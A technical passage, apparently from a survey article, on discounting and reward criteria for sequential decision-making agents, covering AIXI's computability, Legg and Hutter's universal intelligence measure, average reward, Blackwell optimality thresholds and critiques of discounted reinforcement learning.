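Hutter originally used the iterative definition for AIXI with an infinite horizon, adapting it from the search methods of game-playing programs. Leike and Hutter recommend the recursive one mainly because it is easier to compute, though no version of AIXI is computable. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could use it to create an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows that policy, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment would be computable, so AIXI's mixture would give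 it some positive weight w. As AIXI learned to predict the zeros, its expected value would fall below w. But departing from the policy would have an expected value of at least w, so the policy could not be optimal.

Some functions that no program can compute are still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. Logicians rank problems by difficulty in the arithmetical hierarchy, where Δ₁ means computable, Δ₂ means limit computable, and higher levels include harder problems. The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for an infinite horizon with summable discounting.

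| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ₄ | Δ₃, and not limit computable for some universal computers |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂, limit computable |
| Agent that knows its environment, which cannot end | Δ₂, limit computable | Δ₁, computable |

The entries are upper bounds. Exact optimality is harder because the agent may have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, which may be impossible with any finite amount of calculation.

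The recursive value is easier to compute because rewards are never negative. Each further step of the calculation can only add to the total, so a program can approach it from below. The iterative value can drop to zero at any point. If a model gives a reward of 1 at every step for a billion steps and then stops, its iterative value is zero, but a program that had checked fewer steps could not detect this. With a fixed finite lifetime, the two definitions have the same upper bounds on how hard they are to compute.

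### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability is related to death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may be a model that has no more predictions to make, even though the world continues.

On their alternative reading, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. In the earlier example, the missing 0.1 could belong to either reward, so the expected next reward lies between 0.6 and 0.7. To choose between policies, an agent needs a rule for comparing such ranges. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which for these models equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set.

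If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst future is one in which every reward is 0. That future has the same value as death, and the Choquet integral then provably equals the recursive value. An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst future therefore makes the same choices as one that treats it as death.

The two readings lead to different choices in the perilous environment, where the lowest reward is 1. When the model's predictions run out, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. This raises the value of always choosing action 2, the risky action, from 2/3 to 4/3, so it is now better than always choosing action 1, which has a value of 1. Adding a constant to both rewards no longer affects the choice, because it raises the worst-case reward by the same amount.

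Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI from sums of reward to any utility function that depends continuously on the history, and prove that an optimal policy still exists. If the utility is non-negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate its worst-case expected value from below. Under the death reading, the expected value cannot in general be approximated this way when rewards can be negative. This advantage is limited because Leike and Hutter's method for approximating AIXI needs only limit computability.

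Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. One alternative is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which in the example turns 0.6 and 0.3 into 2/3 and 1/3. In the perilous environment, rescaling would remove the risk and give the policy of always choosing action 2 a value of 2. The same model and rewards can therefore give that policy a value of 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the designer interprets the missing probability.

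## Bounding total reward instead of discounting

AIXI comes to expect that its interaction will never end, so the possibility of an end cannot keep its total reward finite. One alternative to a discount function is to leave rewards unweighted and consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds a fixed bound. Legg and Hutter introduced this restriction in their definition of machine intelligence.

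### A measure with nothing to tune

Legg and Hutter say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They formalize this by scoring an agent on its reward in each environment and combining the scores. Each score depends on how they weigh early rewards against late ones. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) illustrates this with an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then at random. The first agent does better in the short term, the second does better in the medium term, and after step 5,000 they do equally well.

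Under geometric discounting, the random agent has the higher value if γ is below about 0.993, and the other agent does if γ is above that. Changing γ could therefore reverse the agents' ranking in any measure of intelligence that used it. Legg and Hutter want a single test, so they reject any definition with a free parameter. Quadratic discounting would avoid γ, and they find it appealing, but they consider a bound on total reward simpler and more general.

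They call an environment reward-summable if its total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. The value of a policy is then just its expected total reward:

V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The universal intelligence of a policy π is a weighted sum of its values V(π, μ) in all computable reward-summable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

As in AIXI, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

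In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. At step k it can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and slide down at the next step, for a reward of 2^(−k−1). Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, and climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. The available rewards halve at every step, so this environment has a discount factor of 1/2 built in, though other environments in the class have different reward patterns.

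Υ contains no γ, but it still gives rewards at some time steps more weight than others. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 at step k if the agent has just taken a certain action, and no reward at any other time. Describing this environment takes about as many bits as describing the number k, so its weight is 2^(−K(k)), up to a constant factor. The universal discount function that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours uses the same weights. These weights depend on the choice of universal computer used to define K, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the computer can change which of two agents scores higher.

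### Whether the bound is realistic

A bound on total reward is easy to meet in a game such as chess, but it seems an odd requirement for the universe. Legg and Hutter reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot, and that the universe itself does not define rewards for particular agents. The agent cannot fully control this interpretation, because it could then give itself the maximum reward all the time, much as people might with drugs. The most accurate model would therefore add a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. The bound would apply only to the goal system. Legg and Hutter merge it with the environment to keep the model simple.

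This answers the objection about the universe, but someone still has to decide how the goal system spreads a total of 1 over an endless future. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as simple options. A designer who builds one agent for one purpose therefore faces the same choice as before. Υ doesn't require that choice because it includes every computable way of spreading the reward.

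### Folding a discount function into the rewards

Any summable discount function can become part of the rewards themselves. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weights are γₜ, and their sum is Γ₁. Replace each reward rₜ with

r′ₜ = γₜ·rₜ / Γ₁

The new rewards add up to at most (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)/Γ₁ = 1, so the new environment is reward-summable. Their expected sum equals the old discounted value at step 1, rescaled by Γ₁. The observation can still include the original reward, so the agent has the same information and every policy keeps its value.

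In the guessing game with γ = 0.95, a correct guess would earn a reward of 0.05 at step 1, 0.0475 at step 2 and about 0.0003 at step 100. Always guessing 1 would have a value of 0.5. With quadratic weights, a correct guess would earn 1/2, then 1/6, then 1/12 and so on, and the value would again be 0.5.

Folding fixes the weights as they stand at step 1. An agent that adds up the new rewards never reweights them, so it keeps to its plans. The method therefore cannot reproduce an agent that restarts non-geometric weights at every step, such as the one with the two-step window. It also requires ever smaller rewards. If an environment had finitely many possible rewards and the smallest positive one was 0.01, it could give a positive reward at most 100 times before the total reached 1.

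The reverse construction fails because no single discount function can reproduce every reward-summable environment. If a discount function's weights are scaled to add up to 1, a discounted reward at step t can contribute at most the weight of step t. One environment in the class gives a reward of 1 at step 10 if the agent acts correctly, and nothing otherwise. Reproducing it requires a weight of 1 at step 10 and 0 everywhere else. Another environment gives the same reward at step 1,000, which requires all the weight to be at that step instead.

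The timing can also depend on what the agent does. An environment might give a reward of 1 for proving a theorem, whether the proof takes ten steps or a million, or it might give the reward only before a deadline. Lattimore and Hutter note that this approach allows far more complex preferences about time than a discount matrix, and that the environment can also represent the risk of delay.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions the stricter option of keeping totals finite, when rewards can be negative, by requiring the nth reward to lie between −2^(−n) and 2^(−n). This imposes the same shrinking bounds on every environment, so it amounts to geometric discounting with γ = 1/2. It would exclude the environment that gives a reward of 1 at step 10.

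### Finite values without a best policy

The waiting problem gives a reward of 1 − 1/k for collecting at step k. It is reward-summable but has no optimal policy, because a policy's value can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar undiscounted example to show that even a well-defined utility function may have no optimal policy.

Bounding total reward guarantees that near-optimal policies exist, because the least upper bound on value is finite. An agent that collects its reward at step 100 falls only 0.01 short of that bound.

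The distinction also affects Υ. Legg and Hutter write the upper limit of Υ as a maximum, which AIXI attains. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak technical conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. Some agent therefore attains the upper limit of Υ if and only if that environment has an optimal policy. The bound on total reward guarantees that Υ has a least upper bound, but not that any agent attains it.

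The waiting problem needs infinitely many states, because the reward depends on the date. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) cites a standard result that an optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions and total rewards are well defined. The value can still jump at the optimal policy. Suppose an agent can stay for a reward of 0, or leave once for a reward of −1. Staying forever is optimal and has value 0. But an agent that leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step, however small, is certain to leave eventually, so its value is −1.

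### The condition that guarantees an optimum

Let R(t) be the least upper bound, over all policies, on the total reward that an agent at step 1 expects after step t. A stronger condition, that R(t) tends to zero as t grows, guarantees an optimal policy in infinite environments too. Two policies that agree for the first t steps differ in value by at most R(t), so R(t) can replace the remaining discount weight in the existence proof for summable discount functions. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

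The waiting problem fails this condition. However large t is, an agent can wait until after step t and still collect almost 1, so R(t) is always 1.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use a weaker condition, Assumption 7, which requires that for each policy, the expected value of the rewards still to come tends to zero. Their Theorem 8 states that an optimal policy exists if this condition holds, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions and observations.

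Without discounting, every reward-summable environment satisfies Assumption 7. Under any fixed policy, the expected rewards are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so the sum of those after step t tends to zero as t grows. The waiting problem therefore satisfies the assumption but has no optimal policy, so it is a counterexample to Theorem 8 as stated. The same paper includes a version of the waiting problem as an example of the harm time inconsistency can do.

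The error is in the appendix's proof that value is a continuous function of the policy. The proof takes two policies that agree for t steps and bounds the difference in their values by the expected rewards of each after that. It then applies Assumption 7 to both policies as t grows. But the assumption covers only fixed policies, and continuity requires the second policy to vary with t. For example, "never collect" and "collect at step t + 1" agree for t steps, but the second still has an expected reward of t/(t + 1), which approaches 1.

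Lattimore and Hutter correct this in the 2014 journal version by taking the least upper bound over all policies before letting t grow. This gives the condition on R(t), and the new continuity proof uses the bound directly. They point out in both versions that summable discount functions satisfy the assumption in every environment, so the earlier theorem still holds for them.

Lattimore and Hutter say the stronger restriction is necessary to guarantee an optimal policy. Some environments that violate it still have an optimal policy, as the last row of this table shows.

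| Undiscounted environment | Future reward vanishes under each policy | R(t) tends to zero | Optimal policy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game with folded rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collect 1 − 1/k once, at any step k | Yes | No | No |
| Collect 1 once, at any step | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last environment, an agent can wait as long as it likes and still get the full reward, so R(t) is always 1. But waiting gains nothing, so collecting at once is optimal.

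### Values that shrink with age

Bounding total reward can also make a common criterion for learning trivial. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best attainable value tends to zero. If R(t) tends to zero, every agent has this property, because whatever the agent has done before step t, the most it could still earn is on average no more than R(t).

In the guessing game with the discount γ = 0.95 folded into the rewards, a player who always guesses 0 has a value of 0.25 at step 1, while the best attainable value is 0.5. By step 100 this gap of 0.25 has shrunk to below 0.002, although the player has learned nothing. Dividing the values by the share of discount weight that remains restores the gap to 0.25 at every step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that all asymptotic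 results would be trivial without this division.

In the waiting problem, by contrast, an agent that never collects could still earn almost 1 at any time, so the gap between what it earns and what it could earn never closes. The condition that guarantees an optimal policy therefore also makes convergence trivial unless someone rescales the values.

With a single discount function, values at step t can be scaled by the remaining weight Γₜ, but no common scale suits all reward-summable environments. At step 100, an environment whose rewards include discounting at γ = 0.5 has about 10⁻³⁰ of its maximum total left, while one with quadratic weights has 1/100. Dividing values in both by 1/100 would leave negligible differences in the first, and dividing by 10⁻³⁰ would make differences in the second enormous.

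The unused allowance, 1 minus the reward so far, is not a reliable scale either, because an environment may never give out all of it. Dividing by the best attainable future value gives each environment its own scale, but calculating that value requires knowledge of the environment, and the value may be zero. If the agent is unsure which environment it faces, rescaling each one differently would also change their relative importance.

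Υ avoids this difficulty because it uses only values from the first step. It counts all the reward an agent loses while learning, so it measures how quickly the agent learns from its data, as Legg and Hutter note.

### Testing real agents

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns Υ into a test that a computer can run. Legg and Veness generate random programs in a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and use each program as an environment. The agent's score is its average total reward. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the chance of drawing it, so the sampling favours simple environments. Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps per round of interaction, and about 90% stay within this limit.

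They did not keep the bound on total reward, because a tester cannot know whether a program will stay within it. For example, an environment could give no reward until some other program halts, and then give a reward of 1 twice. To check the bound, the tester would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do for every program. A tester could enforce the bound by cutting off rewards once the total reached 1. But in the original guessing game, this would end the rewards after the first correct guess, before the player had time to learn whether the coins were biased.

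Legg and Veness also considered geometric discounting, which would let them stop a trial once the remaining rewards were too small to matter. They rejected it as inefficient for studying learning over long periods, because it gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has probably learned the most. They chose undiscounted rewards between −100 and 100 over trials of a fixed length.

A fixed trial length is a finite-lifetime discount function, so it brings back a free parameter. Legg and Veness report each agent's score as a function of trial length, so their practical test is a range of tests of the kind Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

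*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) argues that limiting total reward to at most 1 is incompatible with its aim of keeping test environments sensitive, so that the agent's actions always affect its future reward, because some of the total must remain available at every point. The guessing game with folded rewards is a counterexample, since every guess matters even though the stakes keep shrinking. The two requirements do conflict if the tester sets a minimum stake. If at least 0.1 were always available, an agent that kept collecting it would eventually exceed a total of 1.

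### Negative rewards

When rewards can be negative, the running total may stay within bounds without converging, in which case the total reward does not exist. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards from −1 to 1 and give the example of an environment whose rewards are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between −1 and 0. Alexander and Hutter therefore admit only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1, which they call well-behaved.

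This condition restricts only the final total. An environment that gives a reward of 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps, then −1 at each of the next 1,000 and nothing afterwards, is well-behaved because every agent finishes with 0. At the start, an agent with a short horizon would value this environment very differently from its total of 0.

Reversing the sign of every reward in a well-behaved environment produces another well-behaved environment, but subtracting 1 from every reward generally does not. If the environment is endless and its rewards add up to at most 1, the subtraction makes the total minus infinity.

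Alexander and Hutter use this symmetry to find a natural zero for Υ. They pair each environment with its reversed version and construct universal computers that give both the same complexity. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both environments, so its scores in the two cancel and its Υ is 0. Legg and Veness similarly use a random first bit to decide whether to negate a program's rewards, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

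The waiting problem is well-behaved too, so the condition does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### Generality against control

Alexander and colleagues leave any discounting to the environments. This has a clear advantage for a definition of intelligence, which can then cover tasks that give reward at any time without imposing one discount schedule on all of them.

An agent's designer may care more about control. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a discount matrix gives the controller an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is. With geometric discounting, a designer can lengthen the horizon tenfold by changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999. If the discount is part of the rewards, the designer has to change every reward that the goal system will issue.

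The rewards also become awkwardly small. With the discount weights folded into the rewards at γ = 0.99, the largest possible reward is 0.01 at step 1 and about 0.0000004 at step 1,000. Anyone supplying rewards by hand would have to keep track of this schedule. A designer who knows how much later rewards should count has little reason to accept these drawbacks. An explicit summable discount function expresses the same preference and supplies a scale for comparing values at different ages.

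## Average reward and discount factors close to one

A designer can also do without weights and judge a policy by its average reward, the limit of total reward divided by the number of steps:

average reward = the limit, as m grows, of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]/m

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does their average, and nobody has to choose a discount factor or restrict the total reward. In the guessing game, always guessing 1 averages 0.5 and always guessing 0 averages 0.25. The average also ranks the two managers of the bus engine, neither of whom was ahead in every period. A manager who never replaces the engine eventually earns 0.2 per period. One who replaces it whenever mileage is high has a low-mileage engine two thirds of the time and averages (2/3)·1 − (1/3)·0.5 = 0.5.

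### What the average ignores

Suppose an agent earns nothing for 1,000 steps and 1 per step afterwards. Its average reward is 0.5 after 2,000 steps, 0.9 after 10,000 and 0.999 after a million. The limit is 1, the same as for an agent that earned 1 from the start, and it would still be 1 if the agent had earned nothing for the first billion steps. Hutter describes the fact that the limit doesn't depend on any finite initial period as both obvious and a problem. Researchers who care about such losses often measure regret instead, which is the total shortfall so far.

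In the waiting problem, the reward arrives only once, so every policy has an average reward of 0 and all policies are optimal, including the one that never collects. Averaging also doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. If collecting at step k instead gave a reward of 1 − 1/k on every step from then on, the average would be 1 − 1/k, and waiting one more step would always improve it.

The limit may also fail to exist. For example, a reward stream might consist of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average is 1/3 after three steps, 5/7 after seven, 1/3 after fifteen and 21/31 after thirty-one. It returns to 1/3 at the end of every run of zeros and rises above 2/3 by the end of every run of ones, so it never converges.

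### When average and discounted value agree

Hutter compared the average reward with an agent's discounted future value as the agent ages. Let Vₖ be the weighted average of the rewards from step k onward, rescaled by the remaining weight Γₖ as before. Hutter proved that if the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and if the average reward and the limit of Vₖ as k grows both exist, then the two are equal. The theorem holds for every bounded stream of rewards, whether or not it comes from an MDP.

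The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the weights are zero at every odd step, the discounted value is always 0 although the average reward is 1/2.

Whether convergence of the average reward guarantees convergence of the discounted value, or the reverse, depends on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter's argument from average reward to discounted value splits non-increasing weights into layers, each giving equal weight to every step up to some date and none to later steps. A discounted value is therefore a mixture of ordinary averages. If all the running averages after some step are within ε of a limit α, all later discounted values are within (1 + 2c)·ε of α, where c is an upper bound on kγₖ/Γₖ, the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon.

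For quadratic weights the ratio is k/(k + 1), which is below 1, so the discounted value is within 3ε. For geometric weights it is (1 − γ)k, which has no upper bound, so the guarantee no longer holds. In general, the average determines the discounted limit if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, and the discounted limit determines the average if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. Power discounting meets both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

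| Stream | Running average | Geometric value | Quadratic value | Near-harmonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the first row, a geometric agent about to receive a 1 has the value (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ). One step later, its value is γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9, the value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever, because the agent's horizon never grows long enough to average out the alternating rewards. When the runs of equal rewards get longer, the agent's value eventually depends mostly on the current run.

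Under quadratic discounting, a run of ones that starts at step k in the last row lasts until step 2k − 1 and carries half of the remaining weight. The next run of zeros carries a quarter, and the next run of ones an eighth. The value is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of ones and 1/3 at the start of a run of zeros. Under near-harmonic discounting, the horizon grows roughly as the square of age, so it covers more and more runs, and the value converges to 1/2 even though the average reward does not converge.

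### Policies that stay optimal as γ rises

A geometric agent can also look further ahead if its designer raises γ. Suppose it can have 5 now and nothing afterwards, or 1 per step forever. The second option is worth 1/(1 − γ), which equals 5 when γ = 0.8. Above 0.8 the steady income is better, which agrees with the ranking by average reward per step, where the first option averages 0 and the second averages 1.

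A reward of 5 now followed by 1 per step has a long-run average of 1, the same as 1 per step throughout, so the average-reward criterion ranks the two options equally. But the first option's discounted return is exactly 4 higher at every discount factor, and few people would be indifferent between them.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The statistician David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962 and proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. In the examples above, the steady income and the option that starts with 5 are Blackwell optimal. A Blackwell optimal policy also maximizes average reward, but a policy can maximize average reward without being Blackwell optimal, as in the second example.

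Infinite environments may have no Blackwell optimal policy. In the waiting problem, the best step to collect on gets later and later as γ approaches 1, and in the limit the agent never collects. Hutter gives this kind of failure as a reason not to rely on the limit.

Between average reward and Blackwell optimality lies a ladder of criteria, which Veinott introduced in 1969. In a finite MDP, the value of a policy that uses the same rule at every step has the form

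V = g/(1 − γ) + b + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1

Here g is the average reward, also called the gain, and b is the bias, or how much more the policy collects over time than a steady reward of g per step. For a reward of 5 followed by 1 per step, g is 1 and b is 4. The first criterion requires the highest gain, the second requires the highest bias among policies with that gain, and each later criterion compares the next term.

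Formally, a policy π is d-sensitive optimal if, for every other policy π′ and from every state, the limit of

(V(π) − V(π′))/(1 − γ)^d

as γ approaches 1 is not negative. The order d starts at −1, which corresponds to average reward, and 0 corresponds to bias.

| Choice | Value of the first minus the second | Better near γ = 1 | Lowest order that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 once, or 1 per step | 5 − 1/(1 − γ) | Second | −1 |
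| 5 and then 1 per step, or 1 per step | 4 | First | 0 |
| 2 now, or 1 now and 1 at the next step | 1 − γ | First | 1 |

Dewanto and Gallagher use a three-state problem like the one in the last row, where both policies collect a total of 2. Total reward can't distinguish these policies, so only a criterion that takes account of timing can prefer one. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) notes that with n states, optimality of order n − 2 already implies Blackwell optimality, so no higher order is stricter.

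### Why there is a threshold

Fix one action for each state of a finite MDP. The values of the n states then solve n linear equations, whose coefficients involve γ. Solving them gives each value as one polynomial in γ divided by another. In the engine problem, replacing a high-mileage engine instead of always keeping it changes its value by

(1.15γ − 0.7)/((1 − γ)(1 + 0.5γ))

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so the sign depends on the numerator, which is zero only at γ = 14/23 (about 0.609, rounded to 0.61 earlier).

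In a finite MDP, the difference in value between two deterministic stationary policies in a given state is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is always zero, its numerator has finitely many roots, so the two values cross finitely many times. There are also finitely many states and finitely many such policies, one of which is optimal for every γ, so the total number of crossings is finite. Above the last crossing, the policies' rankings don't change, and a policy that is optimal for one γ is optimal for every larger γ below 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest value above which every policy that is optimal for its discount factor is also Blackwell optimal.

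Dewanto and Gallagher point to results showing that, below the threshold, the same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals of γ, so raising γ does not always bring the agent closer to the policy it would follow as γ approaches one.

The argument fails for agents that care about risk. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study an agent that maximizes a risk-adjusted total. Discounting shrinks the amounts at stake as time passes, which changes how strongly the agent reacts to risk, so its best action can depend on the time step. There are then infinitely many candidate policies. A weaker result still holds. For each step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted agent uses at step n would maximize the risk-adjusted average if the agent followed it forever.

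### How close is close enough

If the threshold were known, one could find a Blackwell optimal policy simply by choosing a γ above it and solving the discounted problem. The computation that standard algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ), so this method would be slow if the threshold were very close to 1.

Any bound needs some restriction on the numbers in the problem. If the choice is between 5 now and ε per step forever, the switch comes at γ = 1 − ε/5, which can be as close to 1 as one likes. Gaubert and colleagues therefore assume integer rewards of size at most W and transition probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/M. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, use the same assumptions and prove that the threshold satisfies

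1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 4W · M^(n − 1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. They state it in terms of the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ. The proof relies on the fact that a polynomial whose integer coefficients have size at most H cannot have a positive root below 1/(2H). The earlier paper compared every pair of policies. The later one shows that pairs differing in a single state are enough, which gives simpler polynomials with smaller coefficients.

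For the engine, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes them integers, so W = 10, M = 2 and n = 2. The bound guarantees that any γ above 240/241, or about 0.996, is high enough, although 0.609 is enough in this case. For a larger problem with ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, the 2025 bound on 1/(1 − γ) is about 4.7 quadrillion and the 2026 bound is about 950,000. If nothing is random, the bounds fall to about 4.4 million and 1,849. Allamigeon and colleagues also correct a theorem behind some of the 2025 bounds, because its published statement left out a necessary condition.

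Some problems really do need an extreme discount factor. In one that Allamigeon and colleagues construct, an agent can rest for nothing or pay 1 to attempt a climb. Each step of the climb succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. After n − 1 successes in a row, it receives 1 per step forever. An attempt is worth making if

(γ/2)^(n − 1)/(1 − γ) > 1

With ten states, this requires 1/(1 − γ) to exceed about 520, and with twenty states, about 524,000. Each additional state roughly doubles the threshold. If probabilities are multiples of 1/M and each attempt earns a larger reward, 1/(1 − γ) must exceed (2W − 1)·M^(n − 1), so the exponential factor in the upper bound is unavoidable.

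Average reward settles this problem, since an agent that keeps trying eventually averages 1 and one that rests averages 0. But average reward does not count the penalties the agent takes before it succeeds, and with twenty states it can expect to take 524,288 of them.

Deterministic problems are less extreme, but Allamigeon and colleagues construct cases in which 1/(1 − γ) must grow faster than any power of n, though not exponentially. For average reward alone, a 1/(1 − γ) of order W·n³ is enough. They also show that when W is fixed, an order of sensitivity of about √n, rather than n − 2, is enough for Blackwell optimality. The worst cases may depend on precisely chosen input values, since *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives methods for deterministic games that run in polynomial time once small random perturbations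 are added to the input.

A designer may also settle for a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result showing that a discount factor of γ = 1 − ε/H is enough if the agent can get from any state to any other state worth revisiting in about H steps. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, γ is 0.9999.

### Thresholds that a learner cannot find

All these bounds assume known probabilities and rewards. A learning agent has to estimate them, and small errors matter because the threshold can jump. Suppose one option pays 5 now and 1 per step afterwards, and the other pays 1 + θ per step throughout. The discounted return of the first option exceeds that of the second by 4 − θ/(1 − γ). If θ is 0.001, the second option is better when γ is above 0.99975, and as θ shrinks towards zero, this threshold approaches 1. When θ is exactly zero, the first option is better for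 every γ, so the threshold drops to 0.

An agent cannot prove from a finite amount of noisy data that θ is exactly zero. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, show that it can still learn in such cases, provided it can get from any state to any other. Their algorithm treats policies as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance, which shrinks as data accumulate. It then chooses among the tied policies using the next criterion in the hierarchy from average reward to Blackwell optimality. The probability that its current recommendation is wrong tends to zero for average reward, Blackwell optimality and every criterion between them.

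Deciding when to stop is harder. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both gain and bias. Surprisingly, this condition is the same for every level of optimality, so it is no weaker when the goal is only the best average reward.

### Is discounted learning an optimization problem?

In large problems an agent cannot store a separate action for every state, so it uses a neural network or another compact rule that can represent only some policies. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that this restriction undermines discounting in continuing tasks, which never end or restart.

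A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state at once. The Bellman equation guarantees that such a policy exists when all policies are available. If only some are available, one may be better from some states and another from others, so there may be no optimal policy.

A robot alternates between rooms A and B whatever it does. It cannot sense which room it is in, and it has no memory. Pressing the left button earns 1 in room A, pressing the right button earns 1.05 in room B, and each earns nothing in the other room. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

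| Policy | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Neither policy is better from both rooms, and a random mixture gives values in between, so no policy satisfies the definition. A designer who wants a single best policy has to combine the two values into one number, which means deciding how much each room counts.

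One natural choice is to weight each state by d(s), the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. The discount factor then drops out. Write r(s) for the expected reward in state s under the policy and P(s′|s) for the probability that s′ comes next. The discounted value satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′|s) · V(s′)

Now average both sides over s with the weights d(s). The rewards average to g, the average reward. The next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so the last term averages to γ times the average of V. Hence

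Σ d(s)·V(s) = g + γ · Σ d(s)·V(s), so Σ d(s)·V(s) = g/(1 − γ)

The robot's two discounted values, 5.26 and 4.74, average to 5, which equals its average reward of 0.5 divided by 1 − γ, or 0.1. Ranking policies by this averaged value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, for any γ below one. Naik and colleagues note that the identity extends to other weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum.

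The identity does not imply that ordinary discounted algorithms maximize average reward. In the engine problem with γ = 0.5, always keeping a high-mileage engine is worth 1.47 from the low-mileage state and 0.4 from the high-mileage state. Replacing it is worth 1.4 and 0.2, respectively. Keeping is therefore better in both states, and an algorithm such as Q-learning would learn to do so. But a manager who keeps the engine ends up permanently in the high-mileage state, with a long-run value of 0.4, while one who replaces it spends two thirds of the time in the low-mileage state, for a long-run value of 1. The algorithm compares actions from a given state, whereas the identity also accounts for how often a policy visits each state.

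Naik and colleagues give the example of a loop in which going left earns a reward of 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps and the 2 arrives on the last, a discounted agent goes right only when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.84. A high enough γ would fix any such problem, but they object that the threshold depends on dynamics the agent does not know, and that learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximizing average reward directly.

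### The case for a fixed starting point

The argument shows that the every-state definition fails for restricted policies, but discounting does not require that definition. If the task has a known distribution of starting states, each policy has a single expected discounted value from the start, so any two policies can be compared. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that standard policy gradient methods maximize this value by adjusting a policy's parameters in the direction that increases it.

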